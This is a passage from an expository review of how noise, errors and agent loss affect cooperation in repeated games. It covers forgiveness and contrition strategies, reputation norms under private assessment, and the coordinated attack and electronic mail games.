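The next mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also leave both of them refusing. To see where this leads, let x be the probability that a player helps in a given round, and suppose that a fraction e of all acts come out as the opposite of what the player intended. The partner tries to copy the act, so it helps in the next round with probability

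x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e.

This equals x only when x is one half. So in the long run the two players help half the time, however rare the errors are. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that they do no better than two players who choose at random. With Axelrod's payoffs, each earns 2.25 per round instead of 3.

Rarer errors only delay the decline. If one act in a hundred goes wrong, the players still help 91% of the time in the tenth round, but only 57% in the hundredth. The decline is worse if errors can only turn help into refusal, because nothing then restarts the helping and cooperation eventually falls to zero.

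Agent loss makes returning favours less worthwhile, but it also reduces the harm from feuds, since these take time to develop and end when the partnership does. With the same 1% error rate, two players of tit for tat help in about 92% of their rounds if w = 0.9, but in only 66% if w = 0.99.

### How much forgiveness a player can afford

A player can end a feud by occasionally ignoring a refusal. Generous tit for tat, which Per Molander studied in 1985, always returns help and answers a refusal with help a fraction g of the time. If g is one third, each refusal provokes another with probability two thirds, so a single mistake leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 refusals on average. With a 1% error rate, about 3% of acts are refusals in the long run, compared with 50% under plain tit for tat.

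More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but it would also make exploitation more attractive. A player who refuses to help a generous partner still saves c. The partner now retaliates with probability 1 − g, so the expected loss is only w(1 − g)b. Helping is the better choice when this loss is greater than c, which means that

g < 1 − c/(wb).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 0.63 at w = 0.9 and 0.33 at w = 0.5. The table shows how the limit changes with the chance of survival, assuming that two surviving partners always meet again.

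| Chance that each partner survives a round | w | Expected rounds together | Limit on forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.07 |

In games without an end, a cleverer opponent cannot exploit a forgiving player who stays below this limit. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) show in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that, against any strategy that responds only to the partner's last move, no opponent can do better than the best of those that always take the same action. In the donation game, it is therefore enough to check the strategy against permanent helpers and permanent refusers, and the limit is 1 − c/b, the value in the top row.

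Players need to forgive when there is noise, but agent loss reduces how much they can safely forgive. Errors also lower this limit directly, because a partner who means to reward help sometimes fails to. If one act in ten comes out wrong, the limit falls from 0.63 to 0.54 at w = 0.9, and from 0.33 to 0.17 at w = 0.5. Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, found a similar decline in a model with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.95. The highest safe value of g was about 0.6 when errors were rare and less than 0.4 when they were common.

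How much forgiveness can raise cooperation depends on the cost of helping, c. Partners who expect ten rounds together and get one act in ten wrong reach 64% cooperation with plain tit for tat. If c = 1, they can forgive just over half of all refusals, which raises cooperation to about 85%. If c = 2, they can forgive only 7%, which raises it to about 70%.

Gevers (2020), in the bachelor's project *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, reports what looks like the opposite result. Agents moved around a grid, played the prisoner's dilemma with neighbours, and died when they ran out of energy. Up to 10% of their moves went wrong. Harsher conditions favoured more generous strategies, including one that forgave 60% of defections, although contrite strategies did best when uncertainty was high. However, deaths in this simulation depended on how agents behaved. Two defectors gained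 nothing from each other and still used energy to stay alive, so defectors starved once they ran out of cooperators to exploit, much as in Smirnov's model. The limit on forgiveness assumes that death is equally likely whatever an agent does. If defection itself tends to be fatal, a population can be more forgiving.

Forgiveness can also undermine itself gradually. In a population where everyone is generous, unconditional helpers do about as well as anyone else and can become common by chance. Refusers can then invade by exploiting these helpers, even if they could not have invaded the original population. Boyd and Mathew call this indirect invasion.

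### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

A player who knows it made a mistake can also end the feud by accepting the retaliation without hitting back. Contrite tit for tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, does this by tracking each player's standing. A player loses its good standing by refusing without provocation and regains it by helping. It refuses only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. If player A refuses by mistake, player B refuses in the next round while A helps, and then both go back to helping.

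Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, doesn't need the idea of standing. A player helps if both players did the same thing in the previous round and refuses otherwise. After A's mistake the two players have done different things, so both refuse in the next round. Because both refused, both help in the round after that. Nowak and Sigmund drew attention to this rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), where it did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolving populations.

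The two rules differ when the error is in perception. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, traced this move by move. Suppose A helps but B thinks A refused. Under contrite tit for tat, B refuses and considers this justified. A knows it helped, so it sees an unprovoked refusal and retaliates. Each believes the other is at fault, so neither is contrite, and they take turns refusing as players of tit for tat would. Under win-stay, lose-shift, only B refuses in the next round, both refuse in the round after that, and then they help each other again.

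The table compares these rules for b = 3 and c = 1. The second column gives the value w must exceed for helping to be better than refusing when both partners have been cooperating.

| Strategy | Minimum w | After a mistaken refusal | After a misread act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0.33 | They take turns refusing | They take turns refusing |
| Generous tit for tat, g = 1/3 | 0.50 | Refusals die out | Refusals die out |
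| Contrite tit for tat | 0.33 | Both help again after one retaliation | They take turns refusing |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.50 | Both help again after a round of mutual refusal | Both help again after a round of mutual refusal |

Contrition tolerates as much agent loss as plain tit for tat, because a player who refuses on purpose gets the same punishment under both. Win-stay, lose-shift needs w > c/(b − c), which no partnership can satisfy if the benefit is less than twice the cost. It is also a poor defence against permanent refusers, because it helps them in every other round.

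When partners often die but know their own mistakes, contrition is the better way to restore cooperation. When they misread each other, they need forgiveness or win-stay, lose-shift, both of which require longer partnerships. A gift lost on the way counts as a misreading, because the sender knows it sent the gift and the recipient knows nothing arrived, so neither has reason to apologise.

Mistakes can make reciprocity more stable in one respect. Without errors, members of a tit for tat population never refuse each other, so strategies that would respond differently to a refusal earn the same and can spread by chance. With errors, every response eventually occurs, and selection can act on it. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a modified tit for tat can then be evolutionarily stable. Unconditional refusal can also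 be stable, so this does not explain how reciprocity starts. However, in simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues with a high temptation to defect and one error per thousand moves, populations of unconditional defectors eventually gave way to contrite tit for tat or to a similar rule called Remorse.

The best rule also depends on what other players do. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and that contrite tit for tat did even better against players who had. The errors in their study were mistakes in carrying out a choice, the kind that contrition can handle.

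Nobody has measured how often partners misread each other in ordinary life, but Boyd and Mathew suspect it is common. People often don't know how much someone gave up to do them a favour, and they tend to side with themselves in disputes. Boyd and Mathew cite a sample of 92 business joint ventures, only 32 of which were still operating after seven years, though misunderstanding is only one possible reason for failure. They also suggest that frequent misreadings could explain why there is so little good evidence of reciprocity in other animals, even in species whose members recognise each other and meet often. Humans, by contrast, can ask a third party to settle what happened.

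### Partners who repair mistakes differently

Two rules that each correct errors well when paired with themselves may not do so when paired with each other. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated the payoffs when win-stay, lose-shift meets contrite tit for tat and errors are very rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets about 1.1 per round instead of 2. After a mistake, the contrite player waits for an apology, while the win-stay, lose-shift player waits for a round in which both do the same thing.

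Even small differences can have this effect. All-or-none strategies are a stricter form of win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player helps only if both players did the same thing in each of the last k rounds. If one player requires one such round and its partner requires two, both refuse after a mistake. The first player then helps while the second still refuses, so their moves differ and the count starts again. Without a further error, they never again help in the same round. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) describes a family of strategies that can correct errors with each other even when their thresholds for cooperating differ, although they cooperate most when their thresholds are the same.

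This could be a serious problem in a group that keeps losing members. Two long-standing partners have time to settle on the same way of making up after a mistake, but a replacement may use a different one.

### Axelrod's tournament with and without noise

Tit for tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980. Anatol Rapoport submitted the strategy, which won the first tournament against 13 others and the second in a field of 63 programs. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was simple, never defected first, retaliated promptly, forgave afterwards and did not try to outscore its opponent.

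The code that ran the second tournament is lost, but the programs that competed in it survive. Knight and colleagues got the original Fortran to run again and had every program play every other program and a copy of itself. Each pair played five matches, with lengths between 63 and 308 moves. Axelrod's report lists only four of these lengths, so Knight and colleagues worked out the fifth from the reported average. They also fixed a bug in the program that had originally come second, and it came twelfth in the new tournament. Because some programs make random choices, the researchers repeated the tournament 25,000 times.

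Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's program, k42r, won 31%, so Axelrod might well have announced a different winner with different random numbers. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether its opponent appears to be playing at random or defecting too often to be worth cooperating with.

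These extra features helped little without noise, when most programs cooperated readily. They became more useful when each move had a 1% chance of being flipped. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking moved to the top. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 65% for the average program and 70% for tit for tat. In this field, slightly less cooperative programs did better under noise. This does not contradict the case for forgiveness, because many opponents had no way to end a feud, so a generous program could keep helping them and get nothing in return.

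Knight and colleagues then added 209 newer strategies. Without noise, the best of Axelrod's original entries, again Borufsen's, came sixteenth out of 272, mostly behind computer-trained strategies. The best original entry came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. Some of the complicated programs from 1980 were dealing with noise, which the original tournament did not include.

These tournaments provide little evidence about agent loss. Axelrod announced a 0.35% chance of a match ending after each move, equivalent to each partner having a better than 99.8% chance of surviving a round. A strategy can lose a few moves to a feud, or spend 25 moves studying its opponent, and still have plenty of time to benefit, but in a partnership that lasts five rounds, Borufsen's program would never reach its first check.

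### Whether a longer memory helps

Remembering more than the last move might help a player tell a mistake from a policy. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) compared families of strategies instead of individual ones, and examined how large b/c must be for cooperation to prevail when agents on a network copy successful neighbours.

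On a network where agents would need b/c to exceed 10 if they played only once, the requirement falls to 3.4 in an endless game without errors if they can choose among all fixed rules that respond to the partner's last move, such as tit for tat. It falls to 1.9 if the rules can also respond to the player's own last move, as win-stay, lose-shift does. Even a tiny error rate returns the requirement to 10 for rules that use only the partner's move. The same sensitivity to errors reduces tit for tat to 50% cooperation. Rules that use both players' moves still help when errors are rare, but become harmful when errors are frequent.

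Longer memories generally promoted cooperation when partners were very likely to meet again. When interactions were short, there was too little history for a long memory to be useful. In these interactions, and when errors were common, rules that responded only to the partner's moves did better than rules that also tracked the player's own. Memory is therefore a weak remedy for agents facing both short interactions and frequent errors, because it works best in long, fairly accurate exchanges.

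*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for large populations. In simulations with 1,000 players and a fairly high mutation rate, strategies with a two-round memory evolved to correct mistakes and cooperate almost fully in the donation game. Populations of 100 often failed, typically because reciprocators drifted towards being too lenient and defectors then took over. Larger populations had a greater variety of reciprocators, which slowed this drift. However, many of the simulations had a minimum error rate of only one in ten thousand, and most assumed that partners would keep meeting forever.

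## Reputation and shared norms when news of conduct is unreliable

Returning favours only works if the same two agents keep meeting. In a very large group, or one that often loses members, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Others may still repay its help if they learn of it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) cites experiments in which people were more willing to help those who had helped others, even though the recipients could never repay them.

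An agent, called the donor, meets another agent in need and either helps or refuses. Observers judge the donor good or bad, and remember this judgement or pass it on. When the donor later needs help, agents that meet it help if its reputation is good and refuse if it is bad.

### Image scoring and the leading eight

The simplest way to judge donors is to call them good if they helped and bad if they refused. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this rule, known as image scoring, in 1998. Its weakness is that donors get a bad name for refusing to help a bad agent, even though the rule requires them to refuse. Suppose agent A refuses someone by mistake. B then refuses A because A has a bad name, which gives B a bad name too, so C refuses B. One mistake gives a bad name to a series of agents who followed the rule, much as one mistake can start a feud between players of tit for tat. If observers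 misjudge even a small fraction of acts, half the group has a bad name in the long run.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for better norms in the 2000s. They found eight, now called the leading eight, that produce almost full cooperation when errors are rare and that no rare alternative can displace. Glynatsi and colleagues list four principles that these norms share:

- Good agents help good agents, and keep their good name by doing so.
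- An agent that refuses to help a good agent gets a bad name.
- A good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good name.
- A bad agent can recover its good name by helping a good one.

The leading eight differ on other cases, such as a good donor that helps a bad agent. Two of them, simple standing and stern judging, do not depend on the donor's previous reputation. The table compares these two with image scoring and shunning, a harsher norm that is not one of the eight.

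| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good agent | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad agent | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad agent | bad | good | good | bad |

### What a good name is worth

To find out whether a norm is stable, Glynatsi and colleagues compare the cost of helping with the long-run value of a good name. Helping is the better choice when

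(increase in the chance of a good name) × (long-run value of a good name) > c.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if this holds in every situation where the norm requires help and the reverse holds in every situation where it requires refusal. Under simple standing and stern judging, a good name is worth b. Between two occasions on which an agent acts as a donor, it needs help once on average, and it then receives b if its name is good and nothing if its name is bad.

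The following table applies this to stern judging, with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors.

| Recipient's name | Donor's action | Payoff now | Donor's new name | Expected help later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | helps | −1 | good | 3 | 2 |
| Good | refuses | 0 | bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | helps | −1 | bad | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | refuses | 0 | good | 3 | 3 |

Under stern judging, following the norm is better for a donor by 2 when the recipient is good and by 4 when the recipient is bad. Under simple standing, the advantage when the recipient is bad is only 1, because a donor that helps a bad agent keeps its good reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why stern judging tends to do best in evolutionary simulations, even though both norms require the same ratio of benefit to cost.

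Errors weaken the connection between what an agent does and the name it gets. For both norms, the requirement becomes

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − m)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the chance that observers reach the wrong verdict, m is the chance that an intended act of help fails, and ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If each of these is 10%, b must be more than about 1.54 times c. Another of the leading eight, called staying, tolerates errors over a wider range. Under staying, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient remains bad whatever it does, so a bad name is harder to lose and a good one is worth more.

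These conditions assume that reputations are public, meaning that everyone always agrees on who is good, even when they are wrong.

### One wrong judgement, in public and in private

Suppose reputations are public and everyone mistakenly comes to regard B as bad. The next donor refuses to help B but keeps its good reputation, because everyone considers the refusal justified. B regains its own good reputation the next time it helps a good agent. B loses about one benefit, and the mistake has no further effect.

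The same mistake can do much more damage when each agent keeps its own record. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) gives an example with three agents who at first consider each other good. B helps A, but C misjudges this and concludes that B is bad. C therefore refuses to help B. A and B still consider B good, so they now consider C bad.

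Suppose A then refuses to help C. B approves, but C thinks well of itself and so now regards A as bad too. The group has split, with A and B on one side and C on the other. Under simple standing, the split ends when C sees A help B, because helping always earns a good reputation. C thinks well of A again, helps A at the next opportunity, and recovers its own good reputation. Under stern judging, C sees A help B, whom C considers bad, so C still regards A as bad. A and B cannot change C's mind by helping each other, and only another mistake can end the split.

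In a large group whose members form opinions independently, reputations become useless. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor that follows the norm only if they agree about the recipient. Suppose 90% of opinions are good. Two agents then agree about a third 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so only 82% of the next judgements are good. Repeating the calculation gives 70%, then 58%, then 51%. Agents that never help are also judged good half the time, because observers approve of their refusals whenever they think badly of the recipient. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) explain in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* that refusers then receive as much help as anyone else without giving any, and cooperation collapses.

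### Which norms survive private judgement

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied agents that keep their own records, miss some acts and misread others. With perception errors, most of the leading eight norms were no longer stable. Even when one of them evolved, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

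Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found a more hopeful result for simple standing. They considered all 16 norms that judge donors by their action and the recipient's reputation. In their model, everyone in a large population sees every act but judges it independently, with some chance of error. Only three norms can resist invasion by each of the other 15. Two of them, shunning and judging everyone bad, produce little or no help. The third is simple standing, under which about 98% of acts are helpful if 1% of judgements are wrong. Stern judging is never stable, however rare the errors.

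When 10% of judgements are wrong, simple standing is stable if b is three times c, but not if b is 1.1 or 20 times c. Image scoring can displace it at the lower ratio. At the higher ratio, agents that consider everyone good do better, probably because they avoid the disapproval that others get for refusing to help a recipient whom some observers consider good.

Hilbe and colleagues had found that simple standing failed. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their different result to the different questions the two groups studied. They tested whether a norm that is already common can resist a rare rival, while Hilbe and colleagues examined how likely new strategies were to take over a population in which chance also plays a part.

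The result also depends on everyone seeing the same acts. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent, as they are when only one observer sees each act. Suppose A must decide whether to help B while C watches. C's verdict depends on C's opinion of B, but A's opinion of B provides no information about C's. A therefore gains nothing by helping only those it considers good. It does best by helping everyone if the average reward for helping is greater than c, and by helping no one if it is smaller. The proof applies when a single norm faces a single rival, so a mixture of several strategies might still sustain cooperation.

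In Le and Baek's model, missed acts only made opinions form later. Here they can also undermine cooperation, because agents that have seen different acts have less reason to agree.

### Restoring agreement

Gossip can restore agreement when opinions have diverged. In one version of Murase and Hilbe's model, agents first judge what they have seen, and then randomly chosen pairs exchange opinions about other members. Without gossip, opinions are independent. The longer agents gossip, the closer the group comes to having public reputations. Stability depends on how likely agent C is to think well of agent B if agent A does. Agents can therefore benefit from adopting a common opinion even when it is wrong, because a shared mistake about B deprives B of one benefit, while a disagreement can spread.

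Averaging opinions is less effective. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) models agents whose opinions and help can take any value between 0 and 1, and who repeatedly move their opinions towards the group's average. Only four of the leading eight norms then recover from errors well enough to sustain full cooperation, and these are the ones under which a good agent keeps its good reputation after helping a bad one. Stern judging still fails because agents can agree on an intermediate opinion. If everyone rates everyone else at 0.9, donors give 0.9 of the full help and observers rate this at 0.82, which is the same decline as before. Agents who judge slightly differently can still invade populations that follow the four successful norms.

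An institution can instead broadcast a definite verdict to everyone. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, the institution's members observe donors and judge them. With a single judge who is wrong 10% of the time, stern judging is stable if b is more than 1.25 times c, and donors help 90% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, agents gain an average of 1.8 each per round from having the institution, so they would be willing to pay a tax of up to that much to keep it.

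Agents have an incentive to evade this tax. The institution can deter evasion among donors who otherwise follow the norm by auditing them and giving evaders a bad reputation. If the tax is a quarter of the maximum, the institution must catch evaders more than a quarter of the time. Its own members also need to be audited, because they might sell good reputations for bribes. If the group has only one judge and that judge dies, only private opinions remain. A group that often loses members would therefore need several judges and a record that outlasts them.

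Kessinger and Plotkin don't explain how such an institution begins. Agents may have little reason to join until many others have. In Anagnou, Salge and Lewis's *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025), an institution needed fewer initial cooperators to become established when agents' estimates of the expected punishment for free-riding were noisy but correct on average.

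### Five kinds of faulty information

Different failures have different effects even when reputations are public. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares five of them and also considers costly punishment, in which a donor pays to reduce a bad agent's payoff instead of refusing to help. The table applies the paper's formulas to a failure that occurs one time in five.

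| What goes wrong | b/c must exceed | Does costly punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act, and the donor's name stays the same | 1 | Not needed |
| Nobody knows the recipient's reputation | 1.25 | Yes |
| Observers reach the wrong verdict | 1.67 | No |
| A donor means to help but fails | 1.25 | No |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | 1.25 | Yes |

Unseen acts make no difference because two effects cancel out. If observers see only half of all acts, each act is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts twice as long.

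Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, had already studied agents that must act and judge without knowing the recipient's reputation. In Kim and Murase's version, full cooperation requires donors to treat unknown recipients as good, so a bad agent gets help whenever the donor doesn't know its reputation. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable only if donors know the reputations of more than a third of recipients.

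Costly punishment can lower this requirement. If a donor can give up 0.5 units of payoff to take 4 from a bad agent, donors need to know the reputation of only about one recipient in seven. The group loses very little to punishment because almost everyone helps, so donors rarely have anyone to punish.

Punishment does harm when errors give bad reputations to agents that tried to follow the norm. Donors then punish these agents repeatedly, and everyone can end up worse off than in a group where nobody helps. The last row of the table covers only refusals that observers mistake for help. If observers mistook help for refusal, donors would punish helpers, so punishment would presumably do harm in that case too.

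### What agent loss adds

Most of these models assume that agents live long enough for reputations to settle. When agents may die, reputation has an advantage over returned favours because the agent that was helped need not survive. The helper must still survive to benefit, but anyone who knows its good reputation can help it in return. If each agent survives a round with probability s, and a helper needs help in the next round, helping is worthwhile when sb > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, s must exceed 0.33, compared with 0.58 when only the original partner can return the help.

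This advantage disappears if the record is lost too. If only one witness saw the help and has told nobody, that witness must also survive, and s must again be more than 0.58. The witness must then meet the helper or tell somebody who will. Gossip and public announcements reduce this risk by giving more agents a copy of the record.

Short lives also make missed acts more harmful. Suppose that each agent acts as a donor once per round and needs help once per round, and that observers see each act with probability q. Adding a chance of death to Kim and Murase's reasoning gives

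expected return from helping = qsb / [1 − (1 − q)s].

When agents never die, s = 1 and the return is b for any q. The table shows the return when agents can die, with b = 3.

| Chance of surviving a round | All acts seen | Half seen | One in ten seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | 2.10 | 1.62 | 0.57 |

A reputation that lasts ten rounds is of little use to an agent that will probably die within three or four. In the bottom right case, an agent that gives up 1 to help gets back only 0.57 on average. Kim and Murase point out that agents with a bad reputation may also stop trying to repair it if they are unlikely to survive long enough for anyone to notice.

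Replacements for lost members arrive without a record. Treating them as good lets them join in at once, but more agents then receive help they have not earned. In Kim and Murase's model, b must be more than twice c if half of all recipients are unknown. This is only a rough guide for newcomers, because any agent in the model can be unknown at any time. The policy is also risky when agents can easily change their names, because a known refuser can pose as a newcomer and avoid the consequences of its refusals.

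### Why agents would report honestly

Gossip helps only if it is reasonably truthful, and an agent that reports on others may have no reason to tell the truth. In Odouard and Price's first model, agents meet in pairs, decide whether to help, and then mark each other with a 0 or a 1 for the next partner to see. An agent's payoff depends on its own mark and not on the marks it gives, so agents that mark everyone as good do as well as honest ones and can spread.

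In the second model, some agents act as observers in each round instead of meeting a partner. An observer watches another agent's report and replaces that agent's mark with a 1 if it agrees with the report and a 0 if it doesn't. Withholding a report counts as disagreement. Observers may themselves be observed and judged in the same way. An agent that reports dishonestly can therefore lose its good reputation and the help that comes with it.

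Occasional errors are also necessary for stability. As with tit for tat, they cause refusals that would otherwise never occur, and so expose agents that would lie about a refusal. Odouard and Price prove that stern judging combined with honest reporting does strictly better than any rare alternative if errors occur but are not too common, and if future payoffs matter enough.

If agents discount the future only because they may die, this second condition sets a minimum chance of survival. With b = 3 and c = 1, that minimum is 0.33 when there are no errors and hardly any observers. It rises to about 0.44 if one agent in ten is an observer and 5% of deviations do not get the response they should.

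The penalty for lying is fairly small, however. With the same values and a 0.9 chance of surviving each round, a false report lowers the liar's payoff by about 0.24 on average. This penalty is enough to deter lying in the model because lying brings no direct gain, but it would not deter an agent that could gain 0.5 by ruining a rival's reputation or accepting a bribe. The model also assumes that everyone can read an agent's current mark, so it does not address private disagreements.

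Agents may stop using reports that become too unreliable. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's, and tended to ignore outside information when it became unreliable. They could then rely only on their own experience, which is of little use with partners they will not meet again.

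### When noise leads to endless punishment

Agents can also enforce a norm without using reputations, by punishing violations as soon as they see them. In *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023) simulated populations that started with 100 agents and shared a food supply. Each agent inherited a bite size, a punishment strength, and a limit on how much it would let others eat. It punished any of the ten agents before it that had eaten more than this limit, losing a tenth as much energy as the agent it punished. Agents died if they ran out of energy and reproduced if they had enough to spare.

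In some populations, agents acted exactly as their inherited values specified. They punished one another heavily at first because their standards differed, but punishment declined as the population settled on a common bite size. In other populations, random noise altered how much agents ate, what they tolerated and how harshly they punished. Most of these populations never stabilized. Agents kept losing energy to punishment, and the populations stayed much smaller even though food was plentiful.

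After the researchers corrected a programming error, noise still led to smaller populations and heavier punishment, but it no longer appeared to make agents greedier. Because the noise affected both eating and punishing, the simulation does not show whether noise in eating or noise in punishing did more damage.

Noise harmed the population but did not evolve away. An agent that became more consistent would still face erratic punishment from everyone else, so it would gain little.

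## Acting together when messages may not arrive

Some help works only if several agents give it at once. Two animals may be able to drive off a predator that would kill either of them alone, and freeing a trapped companion may take two rescuers. An agent that sets out alone risks harm or spends effort without helping anyone. In the survival game, an agent could protect its partner without exchanging messages, but here each helper needs some assurance that the other is coming.

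### The coordinated attack problem

Computer scientists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s as the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

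Suppose general A sends general B the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B sends a confirmation, but B knows that A is waiting for it and can't tell whether A has received it, so B will not attack either. If A confirms the confirmation, A again doesn't know whether the last message arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough.

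1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack alone, the other general must attack even if the last message gets lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

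The generals cannot attack even when every message arrives, because the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived.

The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. Halpern and Moses show that the generals would need common knowledge of the attack to be certain of attacking together, and that messages which might not arrive can never produce it. Common knowledge can come from a public announcement. If a father tells his children something while they are all together, each child knows that the others have heard it, which they would not know if he had told each of them privately.

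### The electronic mail game

Most agents would accept some risk, unlike the generals, who insist on certainty. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that coordination can fail even among players who only want the highest expected payoff. In his electronic mail game, the players' computers automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations, until a message gets lost.

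The same game can describe a rescue. A scout knows whether a companion is trapped, but the scout's partner does not. The chance that the companion is not trapped is 51%, the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the companion is trapped, the scout's radio sends a message, the partner's radio sends a confirmation, the scout's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each agent then decides whether to go to the rescue, knowing only how many messages its own radio has sent and received.

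In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) give each player a payoff of 1 if they succeed together and −M to a player whose attempt fails. With M = 4, the payoffs when a companion is trapped are as follows.

| | Partner goes | Partner stays |
|---|---|---|
| Scout goes | 1 each | −4 for the scout, 0 for the partner |
| Scout stays | 0 for the scout, −4 for the partner | 0 each |

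If nobody is trapped, any agent that goes loses 4. An agent should therefore go only if it is at least 80% sure that a companion is trapped and that the other agent is going too. An agent is never that sure, however many messages arrive.

- **The partner has received nothing.** There is a 91% chance that nobody is trapped, so it stays.
- **The scout has sent a message but received no confirmation.** Either the message got lost (probability 0.10) or the confirmation did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is a 53% chance that the partner received nothing and will stay, so the scout stays too.
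- **The partner has confirmed the first message but heard nothing more.** By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that its confirmation got lost. In that case the scout will stay, so the partner also stays.

The same argument applies to any number of messages. After twenty of them, both agents know that a companion is trapped, and each knows that the other knows, but neither goes. Better radios would not help, because if each message gets lost with probability ε, an agent waiting for a confirmation believes with probability 1/(2 − ε), which is always more than half, that its own last message was lost.

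In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) found that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they never all meet at once.

### Acting on a single message

Morris and Shin point out that the automatic confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose instead that the scout sends one message and then goes, and that the partner goes if the message arrives. If a companion is trapped and 90% of messages arrive, the scout's expected payoff is

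0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5.

The partner gets 1 if the message arrives and 0 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. Together they expect 1.4, compared with 2 if messages always arrived and 0 in the electronic mail game. Neither has a reason to break the rule. The scout would get 0 by staying. A partner that has received the message knows the scout is going, and one that has received nothing thinks probably nobody is trapped. In general, the scout is willing to go if ε < 1/(M + 1), so with 90% of messages arriving it would risk a loss of up to 9.

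Requiring a fixed number of confirmations makes the outcome worse, as the table shows for a trapped companion.

| Messages that must arrive before both go | Both go | One goes alone | Neither goes | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 73% | 8% | 19% | 1.13 |

Whoever sends the last message still has to act without knowing whether it arrived. A confirmation passes this risk to the other agent and adds another message that can get lost. Sending the same message twice is much better. If the two copies get lost independently, at least one arrives 99% of the time, and the expected total rises to 1.94.

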